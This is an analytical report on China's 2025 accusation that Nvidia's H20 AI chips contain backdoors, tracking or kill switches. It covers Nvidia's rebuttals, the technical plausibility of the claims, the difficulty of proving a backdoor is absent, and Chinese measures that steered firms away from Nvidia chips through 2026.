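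Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law deals more directly with products. A supplier that fails to fix a security flaw promptly, or to tell users and the authorities about it, first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem. The regulator can impose fines only if the supplier refuses to comply or the failure causes harm. It can then fine the company up to 500,000 yuan and the managers directly responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

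### The threat of a cybersecurity review

A cybersecurity review, like the one Micron failed, could do far more damage. Geopolitechs describes two ways a review can begin. An internet platform that holds the personal information of more than a million users must apply for one before it lists its shares abroad. For a foreign supplier such as Nvidia, the review office would have to start one on its own initiative.

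When the CAC began its review of Micron, it said it wanted to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure and prevent problems from "potential product vulnerabilities". The review took only 51 days, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, raised the case directly with the Chinese government.

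In 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, a body with official backing, called for a comprehensive review of Intel's products, citing repeated vulnerabilities and high failure rates. Unlike in Nvidia's case, the government had taken no substantial action by the end of July 2025, according to Geopolitechs.

Nvidia's position was worse than Intel's, because the regulator itself had accused it, but better than Micron's, because the CAC had not opened a review. Geopolitechs thought Nvidia had a decent chance of satisfying the CAC, given the recent thaw in US-China trade talks. But it expected the risk of a formal review to remain high if Nvidia failed and Washington kept pressing for location checks.

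### "Nvidia, how can I trust you?"

On 1 August, a social media account of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, published a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" According to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025), the writer demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia and called security a basic condition of doing business in China.

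The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* gives more of the argument. The writer compared protecting cybersecurity with defending national territory. He imagined electric cars stopping in the middle of a motorway and a patient's equipment failing during remote surgery, and warned that such nightmares could happen at any time once a chip had a backdoor. These examples fit the H20 poorly, because it runs AI models in data centres. An H20 that stopped working would interrupt any service that depended on it, but could endanger a driver or patient only if the car or operating theatre relied on that service from moment to moment.

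China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that the piece never appeared in the printed People's Daily, although news organisations around the world reported it as an attack by the newspaper. The "People's Daily Commentary" account on WeChat posted it with a video from a chatty series called "The Comment Guys Speak". The writer, Meng Fanzhe, who helps edit the newspaper's commentary page, signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" and invited readers to comment.

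The distinction matters because the party uses the newspaper's few pages to convey its leaders' views. An article signed by "a People's Daily commentator" represents the leadership's consensus, and Meng did not use that title. David Bandurski, director of China Media Project, compared the piece to the attacks the party often leaves to the Global Times, a more combative newspaper from the same group. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, promoted it on social media as a "blockbuster" from a party newspaper but did not call it a People's Daily commentary.

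Bandurski thought that perhaps every outlet covering the story had missed this. That is a little unfair, since both Reuters and The Asia Business Daily wrote that the piece had appeared on social media. But neither explained why this lowered its authority, and The Asia Business Daily took the piece as confirmation that the authorities were determined to pressure Nvidia. The piece was still official, since an editor at the party's main newspaper wrote it and an official account published it, but it is weak evidence that China's leaders had concluded that the H20 was unsafe.

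Nvidia answered by repeating its statement of the day before.

### David Reber's post of 5 August

Nvidia gave a longer reply on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and spent most of the post arguing that future chips should not have them.

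Reber began with the range of machines that contain Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. He used these examples to argue that nobody should build a backdoor, whereas Meng had used similar ones to frighten readers about what a backdoor could do.

His main argument was that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of security, so that one mistake does not expose everything. With a kill switch, anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw in the mechanism may be able to disable every chip that has it. Reber called such a feature "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He said governments and companies had worked together to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, whereas policymakers were now asking the industry to add a weakness on purpose.

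This is a strong objection to a kill switch controlled by one organisation. Foster's plan to divide the signing key among several countries would make the key harder to steal, but does not help if the chip's licence check is flawed. The objection is much weaker against a location check that cannot disable anything. Someone who stole one chip's key could impersonate that chip, and someone who broke into the verifier's servers could learn roughly where many chips were, but neither could shut down a data centre.

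Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them through a system called key escrow. Researchers found basic flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system, and the government's access made people trust it less. Reber concluded that an access route for the authorities weakens security for everyone.

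The comparison is only partly fair. The American government announced the Clipper chip openly, so the chip is more like the compulsory functions in the think-tank proposals than a secret backdoor. That supports Reber's case against Washington, because disclosure alone did not win users' trust. But the Clipper chip gave officials access to the content of private messages, while a location check gives them the approximate location of a piece of equipment.

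Supporters of controls on chips had pointed out that people already accept phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely. Reber replied that these are optional software features that the user controls, whereas a hardware kill switch would be permanent and outside the user's control. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decided the customer shouldn't be driving. He wrote that Nvidia supported software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and updates, provided that the customer knew about it and agreed.

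Reber's distinction therefore depended on consent, and Nvidia could still offer location software to customers who wanted it. He spent most of the post attacking kill switches, which the Chip Security Act did not require, and did not discuss by name the bill's main requirement, compulsory location checks. His promise of "no spyware" presumably ruled out secret tracking, but a location check required by law and described in the manual would not be secret.

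Much of the post was addressed to Washington. Reber wrote that some policymakers wanted kill switches, a reference that fit American lawmakers, and that some people suspected they already existed, which fit the CAC. But he did not mention China, the CAC or the H20. He appealed to trust in American technology and to America's economic and security interests, and said that hardware integrity should be "nonpartisan". The debate in Washington also affected Nvidia's position in China, because the company could hardly promise Chinese customers that its chips would never have such functions while Congress was considering whether to require them.

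On the same day, a senior American official made that promise harder to believe. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted the official as saying that there were discussions about "the types of software or physical changes you could make" to chips to make them easier to track. For a Chinese buyer, this confirmed that Washington wanted the capability. It was also slight evidence against the CAC's suggestion that the technology was ready, since officials would have less need to discuss changes if the chips could already be tracked as they wanted.

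### Chinese demands for proof

Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, noted that Nvidia's denial contained no technical evidence and said that trust would require technical audits, code reviews or third-party checks. Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* (2025) reports his comments along with those of Guo Tao, a Chinese AI expert, who said that Nvidia faced the problem of "proving innocence". Guo argued that outsiders cannot see inside a closed chip design and that a company's promises are not enough for a national security review. He suggested that Nvidia open its technical documents to independent auditors or seek an endorsement from an international authority.

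The criticism of Reber's post is fair, because he mentioned internal testing and "independent validation" as good practice but cited no independent test of the H20. An audit could not have proved that the chip had no hidden function, but it would have given the CAC stronger evidence than a promise. The CAC had published no evidence that Nvidia could rebut.

By 8 August a state-affiliated outlet had published broader accusations than the CAC's statement, which had specified only tracking and remote shutdown. According to MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025), Chinese cybersecurity experts warned that the H20 might allow surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development. They called for stronger reviews of imported chips to detect backdoors and flaws in firmware.

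### The Yuyuan Tantian article

On Sunday 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further in an article that described the H20 as neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe. It concluded that "as consumers, we certainly have the option not to buy it". Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) dates the article to 10 August, though some reports give 9 August.

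On safety, Reuters reported that Yuyuan Tantian claimed Nvidia's chips could perform functions including "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. This was more specific than the CAC's charge because it presented the backdoor as the means of shutdown. The CAC had asked about backdoors and separately cited experts on remote shutdown. Reports of the article do not mention anyone testing a chip or examining its firmware.

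The account seems to have relied on American history and legislation instead. According to Tech Edition (2025), it cited a 1992 US surveillance initiative and the bill introduced in May. Given the date, the initiative may have been the project that became the Clipper chip. If so, Nvidia and Chinese state media used the same episode within a week of each other, with Reber citing it to show that built-in government access was a mistake and Yuyuan Tantian to show that the American government had wanted such access before.

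Nvidia did not immediately respond to Reuters. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had spent the previous few weeks discouraging companies from using the H20. The state-media article's advice to consumers therefore matched what officials were telling firms in private.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

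In mid-August, Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge who said American investigators had hidden location trackers in selected AI chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The trackers were in the shipments, not in the chips themselves (Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025).

Five other people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers that contained Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. Reuters could not establish how often investigators tracked chips this way or when they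 had started. American agencies have used similar trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Super Micro declined to comment on any tracking by the authorities, and AMD did not respond.

The report did not support the CAC's charge against the H20. A tracker in a box or a server is a separate device that a buyer can find and remove, and the people in the supply chain did not know who had put the trackers there. Investigators were also looking for chips that the United States did not allow into China, while Nvidia made the H20 for sale there. If anything, the trackers are weak evidence against built-in tracking, because investigators who could get a chip's location from the chip itself would have less reason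 to hide a device the size of a smartphone beside it, although they might still want one to gather evidence for a prosecution.

Even so, the report made China's general suspicion more reasonable. It described American authorities adding devices to commercial hardware, sometimes inside the servers, without telling the buyer. A Chinese official who believed this could easily suspect that Washington might do something similar to a chip.

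Xinhua responded on Friday 15 August with a commentary by Zeng Yan, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (2025), which Reuters reported that day. Zeng wrote that the trackers reflected "the instincts of a surveillance empire" and compared American policy to the film *The Matrix*. He attacked the Chip Security Act as a plan to force manufacturers to put trackers in chips and "potentially allow remote disabling without user consent". This is a fair warning about where the bill might lead, because Zeng wrote "potentially", but the bill did not require a tracker in the chip itself.

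Zeng relied mainly on Reber, quoting his comparison with the parking brake and his description of a kill switch as "an open invitation for disaster". He complained that American politicians ignored such warnings. Nvidia's argument against Congress had become useful to Beijing, but Zeng left out Reber's statement that Nvidia's chips contained no kill switch.

Zeng was also less critical of Nvidia than Yuyuan Tantian had been five days earlier. He mentioned the summons but did not claim that the H20 had a backdoor, and he directed his criticism at Washington. He wrote that China was ready to resume "orderly imports" and to settle genuine security issues through dialogue.

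### Huang's remarks and the outcome of the inquiry

During a visit to Taiwan on 22 August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "made very clear and put to rest" that the H20 had no backdoors and never had (Kurtenbach, 2025, *'It's up to, of course, the United States government'*). He then said he hoped that Nvidia's response to the Chinese government would be sufficient. The second remark described the situation more accurately, because talks with Beijing were still going on.

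Huang said the accusation had surprised Nvidia because the Chinese side had "requested and urged us to secure licenses for the H20s for some time". But according to Geopolitechs, China's commerce ministry had already flatly denied that Washington had lifted the ban at China's request. Both accounts could be partly true if Chinese companies had pressed Nvidia for the chips but the government had not formally asked Washington for them. Huang did not specify who had urged Nvidia to get the licenses.

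His remarks show that Nvidia responded to the Chinese government, but not whether the response included the supporting materials the CAC had demanded, such as design documents, firmware or test results. It is also unclear whether the CAC ever published a finding on the H20. In mid-September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, as CSET noted in its newsletter.

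## Whether an H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely

Neither the CAC nor Nvidia is known to have published a test of the H20, so outsiders have to judge the accusation from Nvidia's technical documents and from research on a closely related chip, the H100. The documents show that the H20 has several of the parts that a location check or a remote shutdown would need, but they do not describe a function that does either.

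### The H20's security components

The H20 and the H100 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Most of Hopper's security features support *confidential computing*, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine, such as a cloud company's administrators. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes give the firmware version an H20 needs for this mode, which is good evidence that the H20 has the same basic security hardware as the H100.

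Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports that only a dedicated security processor on the chip can read the key and that nobody can change it. The chip uses this key to certify a second key, which signs attestations. Each attestation contains 64 measurements, or digital fingerprints, of the chip's firmware and settings. The owner's software compares these with reference values from Nvidia.

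A Hopper chip also checks its firmware at start-up and runs only code that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in a company white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. This protects the owner from most outsiders. To install altered firmware, the US government would need Nvidia's help, a stolen signing key or a flaw in the check. But the check also prevents the owner from replacing Nvidia's firmware with a version that Chinese engineers have written.

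Like other data-centre processors, Hopper chips measure their own temperature and regulate their power. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists the temperatures the card reports and its thermal and power specifications. Operators can read a chip's condition and serial number with Nvidia's management software. Asia Times cited unnamed IT experts who thought Nvidia could use this software to locate its chips. However, the operator runs the software and receives the readings, so Nvidia would learn a chip's location only if something sent the data out of the data centre.

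The server that houses the chip usually contains a baseboard management controller, a small second computer with its own network connection. Technicians can use it to install firmware, read temperatures and control the power, so they can already switch the server off remotely. However, the controller is part of the server rather than the chip, and the server's operator controls it.

| Component | Use in locating a chip | Use in disabling a chip |
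|---|---|---|
| Unique device key | Identifies the chip that is replying | Ties an operating licence to one chip |
| Start-up firmware check | Protects location software from tampering | Offers a place to add a licence check |
| Attestation | Confirms which firmware the chip is running | Gives a service grounds to reject the chip |
| Power and temperature control | None | Could cut or destabilise the power |
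| Monitoring software | Reports the serial number and condition | None by itself |
| Server management controller | Provides a separate network connection | Can switch off the whole server |

### What else remote control would need

An H20 has no internet connection of its own. It exchanges data with the server's main processor, so an outside command would have to get through the operator's firewall to the server, where software would have to pass it to the chip. Several readers raised this objection in the comments on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post in which the American security specialist Bruce Schneier reported the accusation without judging it. Many AI services are online to receive customers' requests, but an operator can keep the chips on an internal network and let only those requests through.

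A remote shutdown would also require someone with the authority and cryptographic key to issue the command, and firmware that recognises the command and carries it out. A location check needs only the software and servers to run it.

The closest thing to remote tracking or shutdown in Nvidia's documents is a routine part of attestation. Before trusting a chip, the owner's software contacts an Nvidia online service to check that the company has not revoked the chip's certificate. The request reveals the internet address it came from, so Nvidia could in principle link a particular chip to an approximate location.

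Nvidia could also cause some disruption by revoking the certificate. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the chip is marked as ready. The verification software normally does this after a successful check, which would fail if the certificate were revoked. But the release notes say users can also mark the chip as ready by hand, and they can turn confidential computing off and use the chip normally. Revocation is therefore a very weak kill switch, and it is not a backdoor because Nvidia documents the process. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has used it to track or disable an H20.

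### The methods Yuyuan Tantian described

The most detailed public case against the chip was Yuyuan Tantian's article of 10 August, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). It recounts the history of the Clipper chip, then uses the H20 to illustrate several ways of building a backdoor.

**Power management.** The author imagined a hidden circuit in the part of the H20 that manages its power. Once the chip had run for a set time, or reached a set temperature or voltage, the circuit would cut the power or change the voltage enough to make the chip malfunction. The author gave the example of a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use.

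A manufacturer could build a circuit that shuts a chip down after a set number of hours or at a set temperature, but nobody has shown one in an H20. A chip that runs day and night would reach a 500-hour limit in just under 21 days, and Nvidia had sold H20s in large numbers since 2024, so such a limit would have caused mass failures long before August 2025. A limit of several years, or a shutdown temperature that chips rarely reach, is harder to rule out.

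Isolating the network would not prevent this, because the circuit needs no outside signal. The circuit also would not give anyone remote control, because its designer would have to choose the trigger before the sale and could not activate the circuit later in a crisis. An operator could run a few chips longer and hotter than the rest, so that they would probably fail first and give some warning.

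The author also suggested that altered firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation at each start-up and, if the check failed, stop the chip from starting, disable some features or slow it down. American researchers had proposed operating licences that would work in much the same way, and Hopper's existing start-up check would be an obvious place to add this one.

Nvidia's documents mention no satellite receiver that the firmware could use to locate the chip, but the firmware might not need its location. The author pointed out that Nvidia supplied the H20 almost exclusively to China, so a backdoor in that model would affect few customers elsewhere. Nvidia's release notes list different firmware versions for the H20, the H100 and the H800, which suggests that the company could send a change to H20 owners alone. But different products often have different firmware, and nobody has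 shown that the H20's version contains a location or licence check.

An operator could isolate its network to stop new firmware from being installed without its knowledge. But if the existing firmware required a licence that had to be renewed regularly from outside, isolation would cause the chip to stop working when the licence expired. Chinese operators would probably have noticed by now if licences expired after a few months, but might not have if they lasted five years.

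Of the ways to activate a backdoor that the article describes, the most realistic is through updates to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Developers have to install new software to get the latest features, and the author warned that a driver update could deliver the activating instruction.

The H20's design makes remote tracking or shutdown possible. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia typically bundles the firmware for the chip's main control processor with its drivers, so an ordinary update can change the code that manages the chip. Nvidia could therefore add such a function long after the sale, without having hidden a circuit in the hardware. The same is true of many other products that receive updates from their manufacturer.

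The author added that a backdoor could also report the chip's location, collect files, record keystrokes and capture screens if the server had an internet connection. File theft is conceivable because a driver has extensive access to the server it runs on. Recording keystrokes and screens is a minor concern in a data centre, where servers rarely have a keyboard or monitor. No one has identified a CUDA release that does any of these things.

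Isolation helps most against this method. An operator can block outgoing connections to stop the software from reporting a location or sending files. It can also test each update on a few machines first, although a function designed to wait several months would pass the test. It could refuse updates altogether, but would then go without new features and fixes for known flaws.

The author's evidence for these claims was that such features were technically possible. An unnamed expert at the threat intelligence centre of Qianxin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, said that a hardware backdoor to disable a chip would be fairly easy to add during production, though expensive. The expert considered software, or a combination of software and hardware, more flexible. The article does not mention Qianxin examining an H20.

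The author also cited the 2024 CNAS report as evidence that American chips already had many of the functions needed to control them. This is accurate about the components, but CNAS also expected its proposed security module to take years to develop, which is hard to reconcile with a finished system in a chip already on sale.

### Accidental flaws and independent research

An engineer can't always tell a deliberate backdoor from an accidental flaw by the code alone, because an attacker may be able to use either and a manufacturer could disguise a backdoor as a mistake. The CAC's inquiry covered both, so ordinary flaws were relevant to it, but they don't show that Nvidia built a backdoor.

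The study of the H100 by Gu and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent examination of the H20. They monitored the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip in confidential mode and found several weaknesses. The contents of commands to the chip were encrypted, but much of the accompanying information was not. Someone who already controlled the server could follow the progress of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The duration of large memory transfers could also reveal their size. None of these flaws would let a stranger on the internet take control of the chip. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

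The researchers also tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses through which the server controls the chip. Almost 8 per cent returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 addresses did in confidential mode, because a hardware firewall hid the rest. Nvidia has not fully documented the control settings at these addresses publicly, and the researchers urged it to explain those still visible in confidential mode. An undocumented setting is not evidence of a backdoor, but there are so many that even an expert cannot fully describe how the chip behaves.

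This study could easily have missed a kill switch. It examined whether confidential computing protects data from the person running the machine, so the researchers treated the chip's own security processors as trustworthy and excluded attacks that only stop the chip from working. But the CAC was concerned that Nvidia itself might have made the chip easy to stop.

Nvidia's security researchers have found vulnerabilities in server management controllers. These vulnerabilities are more relevant to remote shutdown, because a controller works independently of the server's operating system and can change its firmware and start-up settings. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects can be "catastrophic" if the wrong person gains access. An intruder could therefore exploit a flaw in the server to do much of what the CAC feared, even if the H20 inside it had no backdoor. Operators can reduce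 this risk by putting the controllers on a separate, closed network.

The H100 has also passed an official examination of its cryptography, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, a consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process. The American and Canadian governments run the process, which tests a product's encryption against a published standard but does not search for hidden functions. A certificate from the American government would also do little to reassure Chinese officials.

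### Why it is hard to prove that a backdoor is absent

One well-documented discovery would prove that the H20 had a backdoor, but proving that it had none would require understanding everything the chip could do under every condition, including conditions that nobody thought to test. The available methods can provide evidence against a backdoor, but none covers every possibility.

Reviewing the firmware's source code is the best way to find badly written or suspicious functions. Reviewers from the security company NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, a design for the security component that a chip's start-up checks rely on, and Caliptra's developers then addressed them. But according to NCC Group, the industry scheme for such reviews has no pass or fail, so customers learn only that somebody reviewed the firmware in a standard way. Reviewers can overlook a well-disguised function,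 and firmware review does not cover the chip's circuits.

Microsoft reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, was among the first companies to try publishing a short independent audit, which covered its MI300X chip. Nvidia could have offered a similar audit of the H20. This would have answered some of the Chinese demands for proof, although Beijing might have wanted to choose the auditor.

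A reviewer also has to confirm that the code in the chip is the code they reviewed. Attestation helps, since an owner can compare the chip's 64 measurements with reference values. But Nvidia supplies those values, so although a match shows that nobody has altered Nvidia's firmware, it does little to reassure an owner who suspects Nvidia itself.

An owner could try to read the firmware, or compare versions to see what has changed. Nvidia has encrypted firmware on its chips since before the Hopper generation, which makes it harder for both attackers and customers to study. Comparing the H20 with the H100 also has limited value, because Nvidia deliberately made them different. An engineer who found a difference would still have to work out whether it was there to comply with export rules or for some other reason.

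Monitoring network traffic is simpler. If an H20 server regularly contacted an unknown address, a competent operator could notice and block it, so monitoring would be a good way to catch continuous tracking. It would not reveal a function that had never been active, and a short message hidden in the encrypted traffic of a normal update check could be hard to recognise. On a fully isolated network, the operator can be much more confident that no data is leaving, but learns little about what the chip would do if connected.

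Physical inspection can in principle reveal a hidden circuit. Engineers would open the package, remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph them and reconstruct the wiring. A Hopper processor has about 80 billion transistors, so this would be an enormous job even for a government laboratory. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe a modern AI chip is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The engineers would also need a trustworthy design to compare the wiring with, and finding no hidden circuit in one chip would not prove that the others were identical.

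### How strong the public evidence is

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20 comparable to a 2026 entry in the security company Rapid7's vulnerability database about routers sold under several brands, including Zbtlink and MoreQuick. The entry names the hidden program, lists the affected models and firmware versions, and describes how the program receives commands from a server whose address is written into it. This is good evidence because it is specific enough for anyone with one of the routers to check.

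Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, doubted from the start that Nvidia had deliberately built a backdoor into its hardware, according to a press report quoted by one of Schneier's readers. He pointed to the lack of detail in the CAC's announcement but did not claim to have tested the chip.

Chinese commentators who supported the accusation also based their arguments on what was possible. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking. He noted that its chips have private areas where data is encrypted, which would make a backdoor technically possible. He is right that outsiders can't inspect these areas, but their ordinary purpose is to protect keys and customers' data.

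Another commentator cited Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, and wrote that someone could plant malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested. Qihoo 360 has the expertise to look for such code. According to CTILS's *Experts* (2025), it detected the 2023 attack on Wuhan's earthquake monitoring centre. But there is no sign that it or any other Chinese security company or engineer has published an examination of an H20.

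Some sceptics also overstated their case. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, told Asia Times that real-time tracking of chips was not feasible at scale. Huang had said in May that it was impossible to find chips after their sale. Neither remark rules out that Nvidia could build an occasional check of which country a chip is in, which is much easier. There is good public evidence that Nvidia could add location checks to Hopper chips, weaker evidence that it could add a reliable kill switch, and almost none that it had put either into the H20.

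Nobody has published the discovery of a backdoor in the H20, which is some evidence that it doesn't have one. Chinese companies owned very large numbers of H20s, and China has security laboratories that could study them. The authorities might keep a discovery secret to protect their methods or to study the backdoor further. But they were publicly attacking the chip and privately telling companies to avoid it, and revealing a backdoor that foreign experts could confirm would have supported their case more than any newspaper commentary.

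## How Chinese firms were steered away from the H20 and later Nvidia chips

While the CAC questioned Nvidia, Chinese officials also put pressure on its customers. Bloomberg Government reported on 12 August 2025 that officials had sent notices to a range of firms, most strongly discouraging the use of the H20 for government or national-security work by either state enterprises or private companies. Chinese authorities usually do not publish such purchase guidance, which advises firms on which chips to buy or avoid.

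The notices discouraged companies from buying the H20 but did not ban it, and a company that wanted the chip for an ordinary chatbot had more freedom than one working for a ministry. One person told Bloomberg that in some of the letters, officials asked companies why they had bought H20s when Chinese chips were available, and whether they had found any security problems in the H20s. By then the CAC had told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoors". The question about security problems suggests that officials had little evidence of their own, although investigators normally ask users what they have found.

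Reuters reported the same day that the authorities had called in Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to explain their H20 orders. According to its sources, officials were worried partly because Nvidia was asking buyers for information to show to the US government, which might include data about the buyers' own clients. That is a real security concern, but it would apply even to a chip with no hidden functions. One source said that officials had not ordered companies to stop buying the H20.

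The Information, an American technology news site, reported that the CAC had gone further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all Nvidia purchases. Officials may have said different things to different companies, or hardened their message over the summer. In either case, the companies had good reason to follow the advice, because the CAC also regulates the apps and websites that earn them most of their money.

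Nvidia reacted within weeks by telling two suppliers, Samsung and Amkor, to stop work on the H20, The Information reported on 21 August. Nvidia said only that it constantly managed its supply chain to suit market conditions. It reportedly had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock, enough to fill a very large Chinese order without making more.

### From the H20 to foreign AI chips in general

On 17 September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told several companies that month to stop testing another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed it for China using its newer Blackwell generation, but with ordinary graphics memory instead of the fast stacked memory that made the H20 good at inference. The companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to the newspaper. The instruction went further than the August notices because it applied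 to commercial use as well as government work.

The reported justification had also changed. Regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers how their products compared with those Nvidia could legally sell in China, and had concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. If that was the reason, companies were to give up the RTX Pro 6000D because they no longer needed it, whether or not it had a backdoor.

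It is hard to say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the instruction. A day earlier, Reuters had reported that demand for the chip was weak, that buyers found it expensive at about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000), and that some large companies had already decided not to buy it. Huang said he was disappointed but would be patient.

In October the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to inspect chip shipments. The officers first checked that companies had stopped importing the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. They then extended the checks to all advanced chips, including those smuggled in violation of US export controls. China had its own reasons for the inspections, but they also helped enforce those controls.

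On 5 November, Reuters reported the broadest measure, which required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had told projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide, but it could have affected a large part of the market because, by Reuters' account, most Chinese data centres had received some state money.

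| Measure | Agency reported to have acted | Published order | Reason officials reportedly gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and meetings about the H20, July and August 2025 | CAC and others | None known | Information security; Chinese chips were available |
| Instruction on the RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | CAC | None known | Chinese chips were good enough |
| Port inspections, autumn 2025 | Customs | None known | Compliance with the earlier guidance, then smuggling |
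| Exclusion from state-funded data centres, by November 2025 | Not identified | None known | None reported |

Nearly everything in the table comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters. There is little doubt that the pressure was real, because several news organisations with separate sources gave matching accounts of it and Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with them. The exact wording of what companies were told is much less certain, so it is unclear whether a particular company received an order, a strong recommendation or a question that it chose to interpret cautiously.

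### H20 sales after July 2025

Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to 27 July, Fortune reported. It sold about $650 million worth to a single customer outside China, according to its results. Nvidia had already written off much of its H20 stock, so the sale let it recover $180 million, or 4 per cent, of the $4.5 billion charge it had taken in the spring.

In August Kress thought Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 19 November, she put H20 sales at about $50 million, down from $4.6 billion two quarters earlier. At about $12,000 each, $50 million of H20s is around 4,200 chips, enough for about 520 servers.

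Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China". "Geopolitical issues" could refer to the actions of either government. Washington had not published a rule for its 15 per cent share when the quarter began, which may have put off some buyers. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s early in the year, and Chinese chipmakers could hardly have replaced that supply in six months. China's official guidance is the most likely reason for most of the collapse in orders.

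In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. In October he said that it had gone from 95 per cent to zero and that the company was "100 per cent" out of China. He was referring to new sales of AI chips, as Chinese companies were still using the very large number they already owned. He was also lobbying Washington to relax its controls, which gave him a reason to make the loss sound complete. But from August 2025 Nvidia's forecasts to investors also assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

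### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and its memory bandwidth is a fifth higher than the H20's. If Chinese companies had turned away from the H20 only because it was slow, they should have wanted the H200.

The American terms complicated exports to China. From January 2026 the Commerce Department reviewed each export application individually, subject to security conditions. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

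In mid-January Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let the H200 in, and that officials had told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. The officials gave no reason and did not say whether this was a formal ban. About two weeks later, while Huang was visiting China, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, on conditions that officials had yet to settle.

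The approvals produced no deliveries for months. Nvidia announced in March that it was restarting H200 production for China, suggesting that it expected firm orders, but in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it had not yet sold any there. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong. He called the number "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) attributed the delay to continued scrutiny in Washington and Beijing.

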